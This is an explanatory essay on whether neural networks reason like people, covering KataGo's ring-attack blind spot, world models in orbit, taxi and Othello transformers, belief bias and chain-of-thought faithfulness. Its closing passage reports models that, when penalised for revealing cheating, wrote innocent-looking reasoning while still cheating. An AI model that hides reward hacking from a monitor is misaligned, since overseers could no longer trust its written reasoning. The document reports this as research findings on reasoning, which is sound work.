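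The transformer also fails, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only itself may never face an opponent that exploits its misjudgment of rings, so training would not correct the error. The transformer's weakness did appear early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as the program got stronger. But Tseng and colleagues reached this suspicion by elimination. To test it, they would have to train an equally strong program in another way.

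It is less clear whether the programs of 2026 still have the weakness. Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. Ke Jie, a winner of eight world titles who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream in August 2026 that people can now beat the top programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them a nine-stone head start. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said researchers had first used a weak program to beat strong ones, and people had then copied its chaotic style. This sounds like the ring attack, but he didn't name it, and his remark alone doesn't show that any particular program still has the weakness.

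### Would a player who deduced make this mistake?

Someone could use the definition of a liberty to work out the status of a group of any shape, by counting the empty points next to it and working through the moves that could fill them. They would get the same answer whether or not the stones formed a loop. KataGo's network does not, so it seems to rely on patterns that match the rule for the groups that usually arise but not for rings.

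The pairs of positions are better evidence for this than the lost games, which could also come from correct reasoning that stopped too early. In a sample of games that KataGo lost at lower search settings, the ring was on average about six moves from capture when KataGo missed its last chance to win, and a player who reasons by deduction can fail to look that far ahead. But limited look-ahead can't easily explain why closing a loop changes KataGo's evaluation when the liberties and the best moves stay the same.

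A misjudgement of this kind doesn't always lead to bad moves. Partway through its training, the rival relied on an earlier trick, surrounding a large group of KataGo's stones while leaving many of its own open to capture. This worked against strong versions of KataGo but less and less against an early, weak one. The researchers think the weak version was no better at recognising the danger, but kept making unnecessary captures, as human beginners do, and these happened to rescue the group. Someone who looked only at the results would have thought the weaker network had better judgement.

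One objection is that people have blind spots too. Johnson-Laird designed his problem about the ace to mislead people, and nearly everyone got it wrong. Wang and colleagues tested KataGo against a program that had practised against it for a million games while KataGo learned nothing from its losses. No human player has faced such an opponent. If a program could practise that way against a frozen copy of a grandmaster, it might well find positions that the grandmaster always misjudges. The experiments therefore can't show that people are free of such weaknesses.

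This is a good reply to the claim that KataGo's failure makes it less of a reasoner than a person, but a weaker reply to the claim that KataGo and people judge groups differently. Tseng and colleagues ask whether an ordinary player who took over at the critical moment could, without hindsight, reliably do much better. In these attacks, even an amateur could. KataGo's lack of practice with rings doesn't explain the difference, since rings are rare in human games too. People who have learned what a liberty is can apply the idea to a shape they have rarely seen. They may not be strictly deducing, since experienced players judge most groups at a glance, but they can count liberties when a position looks odd.

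Search gives KataGo a similar fallback. The complete program applies the rules of capture exactly to every position it generates, so if its search reaches the capture, it finds that the ring is gone. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move after 1,600 simulations. With 500,000 simulations, it preferred a winning move in eight. They then gave it a billion simulations in each of five positions from games it had lost at a million simulations per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

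The search probably fails there because the network that guides it misjudges the ring. A rival trained against more search also set deeper traps, with the capture coming about eight moves after the decisive mistake instead of six. More search therefore reduces the error but doesn't correct the network's judgement.

It is still unclear how far the error extends. A comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* distinguishes two possibilities. KataGo may have nearly the right concept of a safe group, with one or two faults that training could remove, or it may have many small errors that new opponents will keep finding. After nine rounds of training, opponents were still winning with rings, which suggests that KataGo has few kinds of fault but that each is hard to remove. The attack that uses the repetition rule shows that rings are not the only kind.

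## A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

KataGo's network seems to evaluate groups by patterns that fit the usual cases. Some critics claim more broadly that networks learn which things go together but not what causes what. Planets are a good test of this because physicists know what causes their motion. The sun pulls each planet with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them, and anyone who knows the force can work out the orbit. But a forecaster could also predict an orbit from its shape alone, without knowing the force.

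### Good positions, bad forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The simulation followed Newton's laws but ignored the planets' weak pull on each other. The transformer received the planets' positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. On systems outside its training data, its squared error 100 steps ahead was roughly a thousand times smaller than the squared error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

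Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network generalised from a few examples of new tasks. Anyone who generalises this way has to assume something, because a few examples never determine a rule. A shopper who sees that two kilos of apples cost £4 and three cost £6, and expects five to cost £10, assumes that the price is proportional to the weight. A discount on large bags would fit the same two prices. The researchers fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a small number of new examples, and looked at how it filled in the rest. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, its answers should depend on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine a planet's motion.

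They made 100 small sets of examples, each using a different simple function of these quantities as the right answer. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each set and compared the copies' answers for other orbits. Every copy should give similar answers for two orbits in nearly the same physical state, but the copies often gave different answers for such orbits and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

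In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions were poor. As a control, they used a simple method that received the masses, positions and velocities directly and looked up the two most similar known cases. This method predicted the forces well, so the examples contained enough information to predict them.

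Finally, they fine-tuned the network on about 9,000 systems with one planet each and had it predict the strength of the force in 1,000 others. A computer program then searched for a formula that linked the predictions to the masses and the distance. Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and ∝ means "is proportional to". For one sample of the network's predictions, the program returned

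F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂)

In Newton's law, doubling m₂ doubles the force, and doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter. In the fitted formula, a larger m₂ makes the force smaller, and the last factor grows with distance. For another sample, the program returned cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The program returned a different wrong formula for each of the five samples. When the researchers applied it to the lookup method's predictions, it found Newton's law all five times.

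Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, which computes one fixed function, and the program could combine sines and cosines until a formula fitted. The changing formulas are good evidence that the network's force predictions follow no simple law, but they don't show that the network contains five separate laws.

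### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network's weights unchanged, and trained a linear probe to predict the force from its activations. On 50 test sets outside the training distribution, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. A formula fitted to the probe's predictions contained the correct 1/r² term, along with a leftover part.

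They also found that fine-tuning weakened the information about speed and distance in the activations. They blame the narrow examples, in which the star always had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system, which has only one star. It fits the formulas less well, because for those Vafa and colleagues had fine-tuned the network on systems with stars of many different masses.

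A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, and the readings were still wrong by about 25% on average. The two results are compatible. The network had apparently computed something close to the force while predicting positions, but it didn't rely on this when it had to learn a closely related task.

### Training that leads to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the network an arbitrary symbol for each. As with the clock-arithmetic network, the input didn't indicate which symbols were neighbours, and the orbit network learned this only roughly. The best linear reading of its symbols accounted for 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.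 Without precise positions for the planets, a network can't precisely calculate their distances, on which the force depends.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers that received coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added a little noise to the past positions, so that the networks learned to recover from small errors, and varied how many past positions a network could see. Newton's laws require only two. For example, an object that was at 10 and is now at 12 will reach 14 if nothing pulls on it. If it reaches only 13, something has pulled it back by 1. For short time steps,

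next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (force / mass) × (time step)²

When a network received only two positions, a probe for the force explained 99.9% of the variation in the force, while probes for the dimensions of the ellipse reached about 90%. With 100 positions, the probes reached 99.8% for the ellipse and about 90% for the force. The two-position network resembles Newton, who calculated forces, and the 100-position network resembles Johannes Kepler, who had described the orbits as ellipses earlier in the seventeenth century without explaining them.

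The researchers got networks to use Newton's method by showing them fewer positions, but these networks predicted less accurately, because noise affects a force calculated from two positions more than a curve fitted to 100. Training that rewards only accurate prediction can therefore favour Kepler's method over Newton's.

Even then, the networks learned only part of the law. The central mass was the same in every simulation, so they could not learn how the force depends on mass. A network has to add the force to predict accurately from two positions, so it is also unsurprising that a probe finds the force there. Liu and colleagues did not test whether their networks would use the force in a new task, the test that the original network failed.

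### Taxi routes and detours

In an earlier study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and directions such as "north" or "south-west". The networks were not given a map. One was trained on shortest routes and another on random wanderings. On new journeys, at least 96% of the routes they produced were possible, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

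If two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination, a driver has the same options after either one. The researchers checked whether the networks accepted the same continuations after both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random routes scored 0.50. The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted the second network's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Correct routes with the same rate of random errors produced a map much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain these flaws.

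Next, the researchers replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones, much like detours around roadworks. The table shows the share of routes that were still possible from start to finish.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the network trained on random routes and found an accurate map inside it. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could read the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. They also edited the activations to move the taxi to a different corner near its destination, and the network usually chose the correct turn from there. A separate signal encoded the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still made legal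 turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

The network makes illegal turns because it loses track of its position. It stores about 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their signals overlap. When a route is already long but still far from its destination, which rarely happened in training, the signal for the true position weakens and another intersection's signal can overpower it. The network then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection but is illegal at its actual one. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the true signal, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. With deliberately awkward detours, the success rate rose from 63.1% to only 71.9%.

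This reply does not work for the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could read only 13% of its intersections with the same reliability. A taxi that always takes the shortest route never has to recover from a wrong turn, so its routes contain little information about the rest of the map.

The training task matters too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, 2025) trained a network on the random routes, and also trained it to make its next internal state predictable from its present one. With random detours at 75% of turns, 95% of its routes were possible, compared with 85% for a network trained equally long in the ordinary way.

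### When a causal model is unavoidable

Detours test whether a system can cope when something changes. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes with enough changes must have learned a causal model. An agent here is anything that makes decisions in pursuit of a goal, and it is told what has changed in its environment. If it still decides almost as well as possible after every such change, its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its goal. The closer its decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate the model.

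The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its forecast. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly forecasting whether there will be a storm. Someone tells it that they have lowered the air pressure with probability p, and have otherwise prevented any storm. A perfect agent forecasts a storm only if p times the chance of a storm at low pressure is more than one half. If it switches at p = 0.625, that chance must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. Similar questions about pushing down a barometer's needle would show that the needle has no effect on storms.

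The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with changes to every relevant part of its environment. Probably no person or machine can, though Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer changes still requires some causal knowledge. Their proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as forecasts. It doesn't strictly apply to a taxi, because each turn changes its location, but they expect the result to extend to such cases.

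The orbit study doesn't contradict the theorem. Its network predicted positions accurately in systems like those it had trained on, but nobody showed that it would stay accurate after arbitrary changes to them. We can also infer little from the theorem about how a system reaches its decisions. An enormous table listing the best decision after every possible change would satisfy the theorem, because someone could reconstruct the causal model from the table.

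### A board that the network never saw

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over the opponent's discs that they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves, without showing it a board or giving it the rules, and concluded that it keeps track of the board anyway. The network also uses this information to predict moves. Richens and Everitt recount that when the board represented in its activations was altered, its predicted moves changed to fit the new position, even when it was unlike any in training.

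Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network marks each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of using black and white. They could control its moves by adding and subtracting the corresponding directions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, report that seven language models learned the board's layout with up to 99% accuracy.

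The evidence is less favourable when networks have to use the board for something new. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues also took networks trained on Othello moves and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks seem to group positions by which moves are legal, which is all their original training required. This grouping is only partly a defect. In the taxi network, intersections with the same legal turns also have similar signals, and confusing two of them often does no harm.

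Learning to predict Othello moves did help with new tasks, however. A transformer trained on moves correctly judged which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% without that training. The choice of training examples mattered, as it did with the taxis. In the taxi study, Vafa and colleagues also tested two Othello networks by forcing moves on them. The network trained on artificial games continued almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed at once. Champions avoid most of the positions that random play reaches, so a network can learn less about the rules from their games.

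### Kepler before Newton

Astronomers also predicted the planets' motion for centuries without knowing the law behind it. As Teoh and colleagues point out, Ptolemy's Earth-centred system made accurate predictions even though it implied that the Moon was sometimes twice as close as at other times. Kepler's ellipses were more accurate but applied only to orbits. Newton's law explained the ellipses and also applied to problems unrelated to planets. A network that predicts orbits from their shape is therefore doing something that people also did very well.

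Most people haven't absorbed Newton's mechanics either. Many students asked to draw the path of a ball shot out of a curved tube draw a curve, although the ball would travel in a straight line. People can catch a ball without being able to say what forces act on it, and those who learned the law at school may not notice when it applies.

To compare people and the orbit network fairly, researchers would have to give people the same list of positions and a few numbers to extend, without saying that the numbers are forces. Vafa and colleagues didn't test people, but they gave a similar task to three 2025 language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten true force values, and most of the predictions were poor. Their training data covered Newton's law, so the models probably failed to recognise that it applied.

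Language models can now also propose laws and check them against data. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tests them on altered versions of published laws, so they can't simply recall the answers. It finds that the models don't consistently pick the best of the laws they propose.

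## Language models and people on tests of logic

In the orbit study, three language models had probably learned Newton's law but failed to recognise that it applied. That kind of failure is less likely with logic puzzles, because the question contains everything needed to answer it. Psychologists have studied one such puzzle, the syllogism, since the early twentieth century. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and the usual task is to decide whether the conclusion follows.

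Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of a valid argument whose conclusion is hard to believe. If all mammals walk, and whales are mammals, then whales walk. The conclusion follows from the premises but is false because the first premise is false. They also give an invalid argument whose conclusion is true. All flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. The conclusion doesn't follow, since many things that need water aren't flowers. The flaw is easier to see when an argument of the same form has an obviously false conclusion, as in "all insects need oxygen, and mice need oxygen, so mice are insects."

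People often judge a logical argument by whether they believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

### Belief bias in early language models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested whether language models have the same bias. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have read the answers in training. They gave these problems to 985 people and five models from 2022 and 2023, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. Each person answered only one problem of each kind, so they could not improve through practice.

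On syllogisms, the people and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic supported the same answer. The people and most of the models tended to accept a believable conclusion whether or not it followed, but their answers depended more on the logic when the conclusion was unbelievable. People and models showed little bias on an easier task, mostly giving the logical answer when a problem supposed that puddles are bigger than seas and asked what follows. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes later work that found belief effects in several other kinds of inference.

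Syllogisms that people found hard tended to be hard for the models too, even among problems of the same type. The models were also less confident on problems that took people longer.

On the Wason card task, the larger models generally did better than people, whose choices were no more accurate overall than picking two cards at random. People often picked the two cards that the rule mentions, while the models more often picked a card to which the rule doesn't apply. But some of the models' errors looked more human when Lampinen and colleagues scored the models' answers in another way, so the difference in errors is less certain than the difference in accuracy.

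Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, kept belief out of the comparison by using terms with no obvious connection, such as "hunters", "analysts" and "swimmers". Of the 64 possible pairs of premises, 27 have a conclusion that links the two outer terms. On these 27, the best of four PaLM 2 models was right about 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for the 139 people in an earlier experiment. Accuracy generally rose with model size, although the second-largest model did slightly better than the largest.

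The pairs of premises that the models got wrong were also hard for people. For example, suppose that no artists are bakers and all bakers are chemists. It follows that some chemists are not artists, because the bakers are chemists and none of them is an artist. People gave this answer only 3% of the time. Most concluded that no artists are chemists, which doesn't follow because some artists could be chemists who aren't bakers. PaLM 2 models also gave confident wrong answers to the problems where people most consistently agreed on a wrong answer, and the largest models were most like people in this respect.

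The claim that the larger models were more logical than people holds only for the 27 pairs from which a conclusion follows. For the other 37, the right answer is that nothing follows, and the models almost never gave it. A model that got 75% of the 27 right and none of the 37 would be right on only 32% of the full set. People also say too rarely that nothing follows, but they say it much more often than the models did. Eisape and colleagues found that the style of their prompt made the models give this answer even less often, so the models may not be completely unable to give it.

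### How newer models do

By 2025 the best models rarely made mistakes on syllogisms. Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models, and six of the models scored above 95%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6%. Each of the four most accurate models scored less than two percentage points lower when belief and logic conflicted than when they agreed.

For weaker models, the study reports differences of up to 47 points, but its measure exaggerates belief bias. It counted conclusions made of nonsense words, such as "zimons" and "glorps", as unbelievable. The totals it reports imply that 64 of the 82 arguments where belief and logic agree are invalid, while 58 of the 78 where they conflict are valid. A program with no beliefs that rejected every argument would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a difference of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B, the model with the 47-point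 difference, rejected about 84% of the valid arguments, so much of the difference probably comes from its general tendency to reject arguments.

Training models to write out long reasoning before they answer seems to make them reason less like people ordinarily do. In conversation, "some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed, whereas in logic it leaves open whether they all left. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (October 2026) reports that where the two interpretations disagree, models with this training favoured the logical one, while models without it favoured the everyday one under the basic prompt.

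Researchers have also looked for the source of belief bias inside models. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that language models learn mechanisms for syllogisms that don't depend on the subject matter, but that these are entangled with knowledge about the world. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) adds that separate attention heads carry the interfering beliefs. Both papers describe entries to a competition whose scoring rewards accuracy and penalises the influence of belief. The UFAL-CUNI entry translates each argument into logical notation, then uses a theorem prover, a program that applies rules of inference, to decide whether it is valid. The prover treats a word like "whale" only as a symbol, so belief can affect the answer only through a bad translation.

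### Placing items on a line or linking premises

Experiments by Russin and colleagues (November 2026) suggest how belief and logic come to compete. In their ordering problems, described earlier, a reasoner can either compare positions on a mental line learned beforehand (the "geometric" strategy) or link the premises one at a time (the "algebraic" strategy).

A simple calculation shows that the two strategies produce opposite patterns of accuracy. Suppose neighbouring items are one unit apart on the line, and a person remembers each position with a typical error of one unit. The table's figures for the chain are calculated with each link succeeding 95% of the time and no lucky guesses.

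| Distance between the items | Right answer from the line | Chain completed without a slip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 95% |
| 2 | 92% | 90% |
| 3 | 98% | 86% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 74% |

People, small transformers and most of the language models showed both signatures. The familiar orders for language models included countries by population and animals by weight. For the new orders, the prompt stated who was taller in each of the ten neighbouring pairs in a row of eleven people.

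Part of the fall in accuracy on new orders could be because the prompt states the answer at distance 1, so the model only has to find it. The amount of reasoning models needed is better evidence of chaining. Russin and colleagues let the models write up to 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words) before answering, and measured how many they needed to get close to their best accuracy. On new orders, this number grew with distance for 18 of 19 models.

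The language models' accuracy on new orders also fell with distance when they had to answer immediately. This is slightly surprising, because a model processes every premise before it answers, so it could in principle arrange the names on a line as it reads and then do better at larger distances. Russin and colleagues suggest that a single pass through a fixed number of layers may not allow enough steps to do this, or that using the layers this way is hard to learn.

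### When the premises contradict what people know

Belief bias should appear when both strategies are available and disagree. To test this, Russin and colleagues gave 99 people eight statements that together ranked nine animals by weight, and asked which of two animals was heavier according to the statements. The ranking matched reality for 49 participants and was shuffled for the other 50, so a mouse might outweigh a horse.

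People in the shuffled group made more mistakes, especially when the right answer contradicted the animals' real weights. They became less accurate and slower as the distance grew, as they would if they were linking premises. In the other group, accuracy rose with distance, as it would if people were relying on what they already knew. Both groups did the same task with the same kinds of statements, so the difference is good evidence that people switch strategies depending on whether the statements fit what they know.

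The language models behaved similarly. The researchers tested 22 models on five real-world orders, for 110 combinations of model and order. In 81 of these, immediate answers were more accurate when the premises matched the real order than when they reversed it. Written reasoning helped with the reversed premises in 98 of the 110, and the models needed more of it for larger distances. Models that knew the real order more accurately did worse when the premises reversed it and they had to answer immediately.

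The small transformers showed the bias even though their training data contained no human text. The researchers trained them on 100 orders of arbitrary symbols, and one of these orders appeared in 20% of the training problems. When the premises reversed this common order and a network had to answer immediately, it scored below chance except on neighbouring items. After a few reasoning steps it followed the premises instead.

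### Disrupting each strategy

When Russin and colleagues altered the small networks described earlier by erasing the direction that encodes an item's rank, the bias towards the common order disappeared. Switching off the two attention heads that attend to the premises made the networks much worse at overcoming the bias through reasoning.

Russin and colleagues repeated both interventions on a large language model, Qwen3-32B, using the populations of US states. Erasing the rank direction worsened its answers from memory but not its answers after reasoning. Switching off 32 of its 4,096 attention heads worsened its answers after reasoning and had little effect on its answers from memory. As a control, they erased random directions and switched off random heads. These interventions are the study's best evidence that the two strategies depend on different parts of a model.

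The evidence about people's brains is more limited. In an earlier study, patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex could not work out an order from scrambled premises. In another, with only 11 people in each group, some volunteers took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs conscious memory, before learning an order by trial and error. They later did better than the comparison group on pairs they hadn't seen together, which suggests that deliberate reasoning can get in the way of gradual learning. Russin and colleagues got a similar result by switching off the premise-reading heads in small networks during training.

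People show belief bias on syllogisms even when they take their time and reason aloud. Belief can apparently affect the reasoning itself, so competition between the two strategies doesn't fully explain the bias. Russin and colleagues suggest that people learn how to reason from experience and reason less well on problems unlike those they have practised. In support, they cite evidence that people improve with practice on problems where belief and logic conflict.

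### Riddles with the trick removed

Familiar wording can mislead a model much as a familiar fact can. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in 30 popular riddles so that the plain answer became correct. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, the day after he arrived, so there is nothing to explain.

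The researchers gave all 60 problems to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ten times each. They also gave six problems each to 100 people at Princeton, who wrote their answers on paper with no time limit.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The overall scores were almost the same, 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for people, so they don't show that the two groups made different kinds of mistakes. The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, while people had taken the riddle too literally in 57.6% of their wrong answers to real ones.

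Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each real riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version.

However, all nine models had extended reasoning turned off and had to explain their answers in one sentence. Written reasoning helped models override familiar orders in Russin and colleagues' experiments, so it might have helped here too. The weakness also varied between models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro switched to a plain answer on most of the altered riddles. Some of the altered problems are also odd, because "How is that possible?" normally implies that something needs explaining. Looking for a trick is a reasonable response, although people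 saw the same wording and mostly didn't look for one.

The comparison also isn't quite fair on memory, because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, while the models had evidently read many of them. The study therefore can't show whether people who know the horse riddle would also miss that the altered version has no trick. The researchers did find that models answering immediately, unlike people new to the riddles, often respond to what a question resembles.

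### Do hard problems take models longer?

In 2025 Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported that models write more on problems that take people longer, across seven kinds of reasoning task. For syllogisms, the correlation between people's response times and the length of the models' writing was 0.43. But as Arthur (September 2026) points out, a syllogism's form partly reveals its difficulty. "All A are B, all B are C, so all A are C" looks easier than "some A are not B, all C are B, so some A are not C". A model could have learned to write more about forms that look hard, without needing the extra writing to solve them.

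Arthur used the story task described earlier to avoid this problem. In one story, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. The phone fits better, but you can't tell this from the form of the problem.

Arthur also measured how consistent response times were across people. Comparing random halves of the participants gave an estimated reliability of 0.86, where 1 would mean no noise. The model that matched people's times most closely, GPT-OSS-120B, accounted for about 35% of the variation that a perfect predictor could explain. The rest could come from differences in procedure or from noise in the models' output. Noise is certainly part of it, because averaging 25 runs of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B raised its correlation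 with people's times from 0.41 to 0.55.

People's errors also overlapped with those of models other than DeepSeek-R1. When at least three-quarters of the models chose the wrong explanation, people were right 48.7% of the time, about what they would get by guessing.

Critics of de Varda and colleagues have argued in print that these correlations don't show that people and models use the same algorithm, and some doubt that the length of a model's writing measures effort at all. The first objection is right, because an ambiguous story is likely to be hard for almost any procedure.

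### The dispute over collapsing accuracy

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models trained to reason failed abruptly once puzzles got large enough. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks (255 moves), but its success rate collapsed at nine (511 moves). *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) recounts that the models also wrote less once the puzzles became too hard, which looked like giving up.

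Critics replied that the test measured the ability to write out a very long list without a mistake. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test of whether several models could write a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and others nearly always wrote a correct one. The models could therefore produce a general method, though they could have recalled it, since it is a textbook example.

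Slips could explain much of the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. A model that gets each move wrong 0.67% of the time will complete 255 moves without error about 18% of the time, and 511 moves about 3% of the time. A person who knew the method and had to dictate 511 moves would probably slip too. But slips at this rate can't explain the failures on shorter puzzles. R1 also collapsed on an 11-move version of River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying people under restrictions. With the same error rate, it would have succeeded 93% of the time. R1 still collapsed on every puzzle when the Apple researchers removed the randomness from its choice of words.

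The collapse therefore seems to have had more than one cause. Long lists exaggerated it on one puzzle, while the model searched badly for solutions on another. All these results concern models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to what models of late 2026 can do.

### Why people and models share errors

Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for belief bias in language models. Models may copy bad reasoning from the human writing they are trained on, or people and models may each learn the bias because it usually helps. Most statements they encounter are believable, so favouring believable conclusions usually gives the right answer.

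Russin and colleagues' experiments with small transformers support the second explanation, at least as a possibility. The transformers had only seen arbitrary symbols, so they could not have copied the bias from people. Making one order common was enough to produce it. Language models may still have picked up some of their errors by imitating people.

Even a close match between a language model's errors and people's can't show what procedure the model used. Eisape and colleagues compared PaLM 2 with mReasoner, a computer program that implements Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models. Its settings control, for instance, how readily it looks for a counterexample before accepting a conclusion. The larger PaLM 2 models behaved more like versions of mReasoner that look for counterexamples often, even when the researchers considered only wrong answers. In describing the larger models as more deliberative,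 the researchers assume that the models reason by the program's strategies, and they acknowledge that other theories might fit as well.

Anthony (2026), in *AI Mental Models*, trained a network with only 635 weights to predict how people's answers to each of the 64 syllogisms are spread over nine possible responses. On syllogisms left out of its training, its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with people's answers. The network was inspired by the theory of mental models, but it doesn't build a model of a situation, search for a counterexample and revise its conclusion. It still predicts people's mistakes about as well as mReasoner, a program that does follow those steps. The best published fit for mReasoner is about 0.80, although the two tests weren't the same.

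## Whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

Errors and response times are only indirect evidence of how an answer was reached. Models trained to reason at length seem to provide more direct evidence, because they write out their steps before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, in which a model finds the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The model adds 25 and 144, takes the square root of 169 to get 13 cm for the third side, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

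This reads like a deduction, with each line following from earlier ones, but it shows how the model reached 30 only if the model used those lines to get there. Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it identifies all the important causes of the answer and correctly describes how they led to it, even if it leaves out details such as the individual multiplications inside the network.

### What the training rewards

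A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and everything it has written becomes input for the next. Writing therefore lets it store partial results for later use and carry out a longer chain of operations than one pass through its layers allows. Kempt and Lavie cite a proof that transformers can solve strictly more kinds of problems if they write intermediate steps than if they must answer immediately.

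Developers often begin by training a model to imitate step-by-step solutions that people have written. Then they use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, such as 17 × 24, several times, a program checks each final answer, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely.

| Written steps | Answer | Rewarded? |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 | 408 | Yes |
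| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58 | 408 | Yes |
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 58 | 398 | No |

The second answer gets the same reward as the first, even though it doesn't follow from the steps above it. The third gets no reward, although it does follow from its steps. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) points out that DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way, checking only whether the answer was correct.

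Some training scores the steps too, using human preferences or a program that checks them. This favours text that is logical or that people like, but it still doesn't compare the text with the model's activations, so a tidy invented derivation would score as well as an accurate account. Scoring the text can even make it less informative. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which models penalised for text that revealed cheating learned to write innocent-looking text while they went on cheating.

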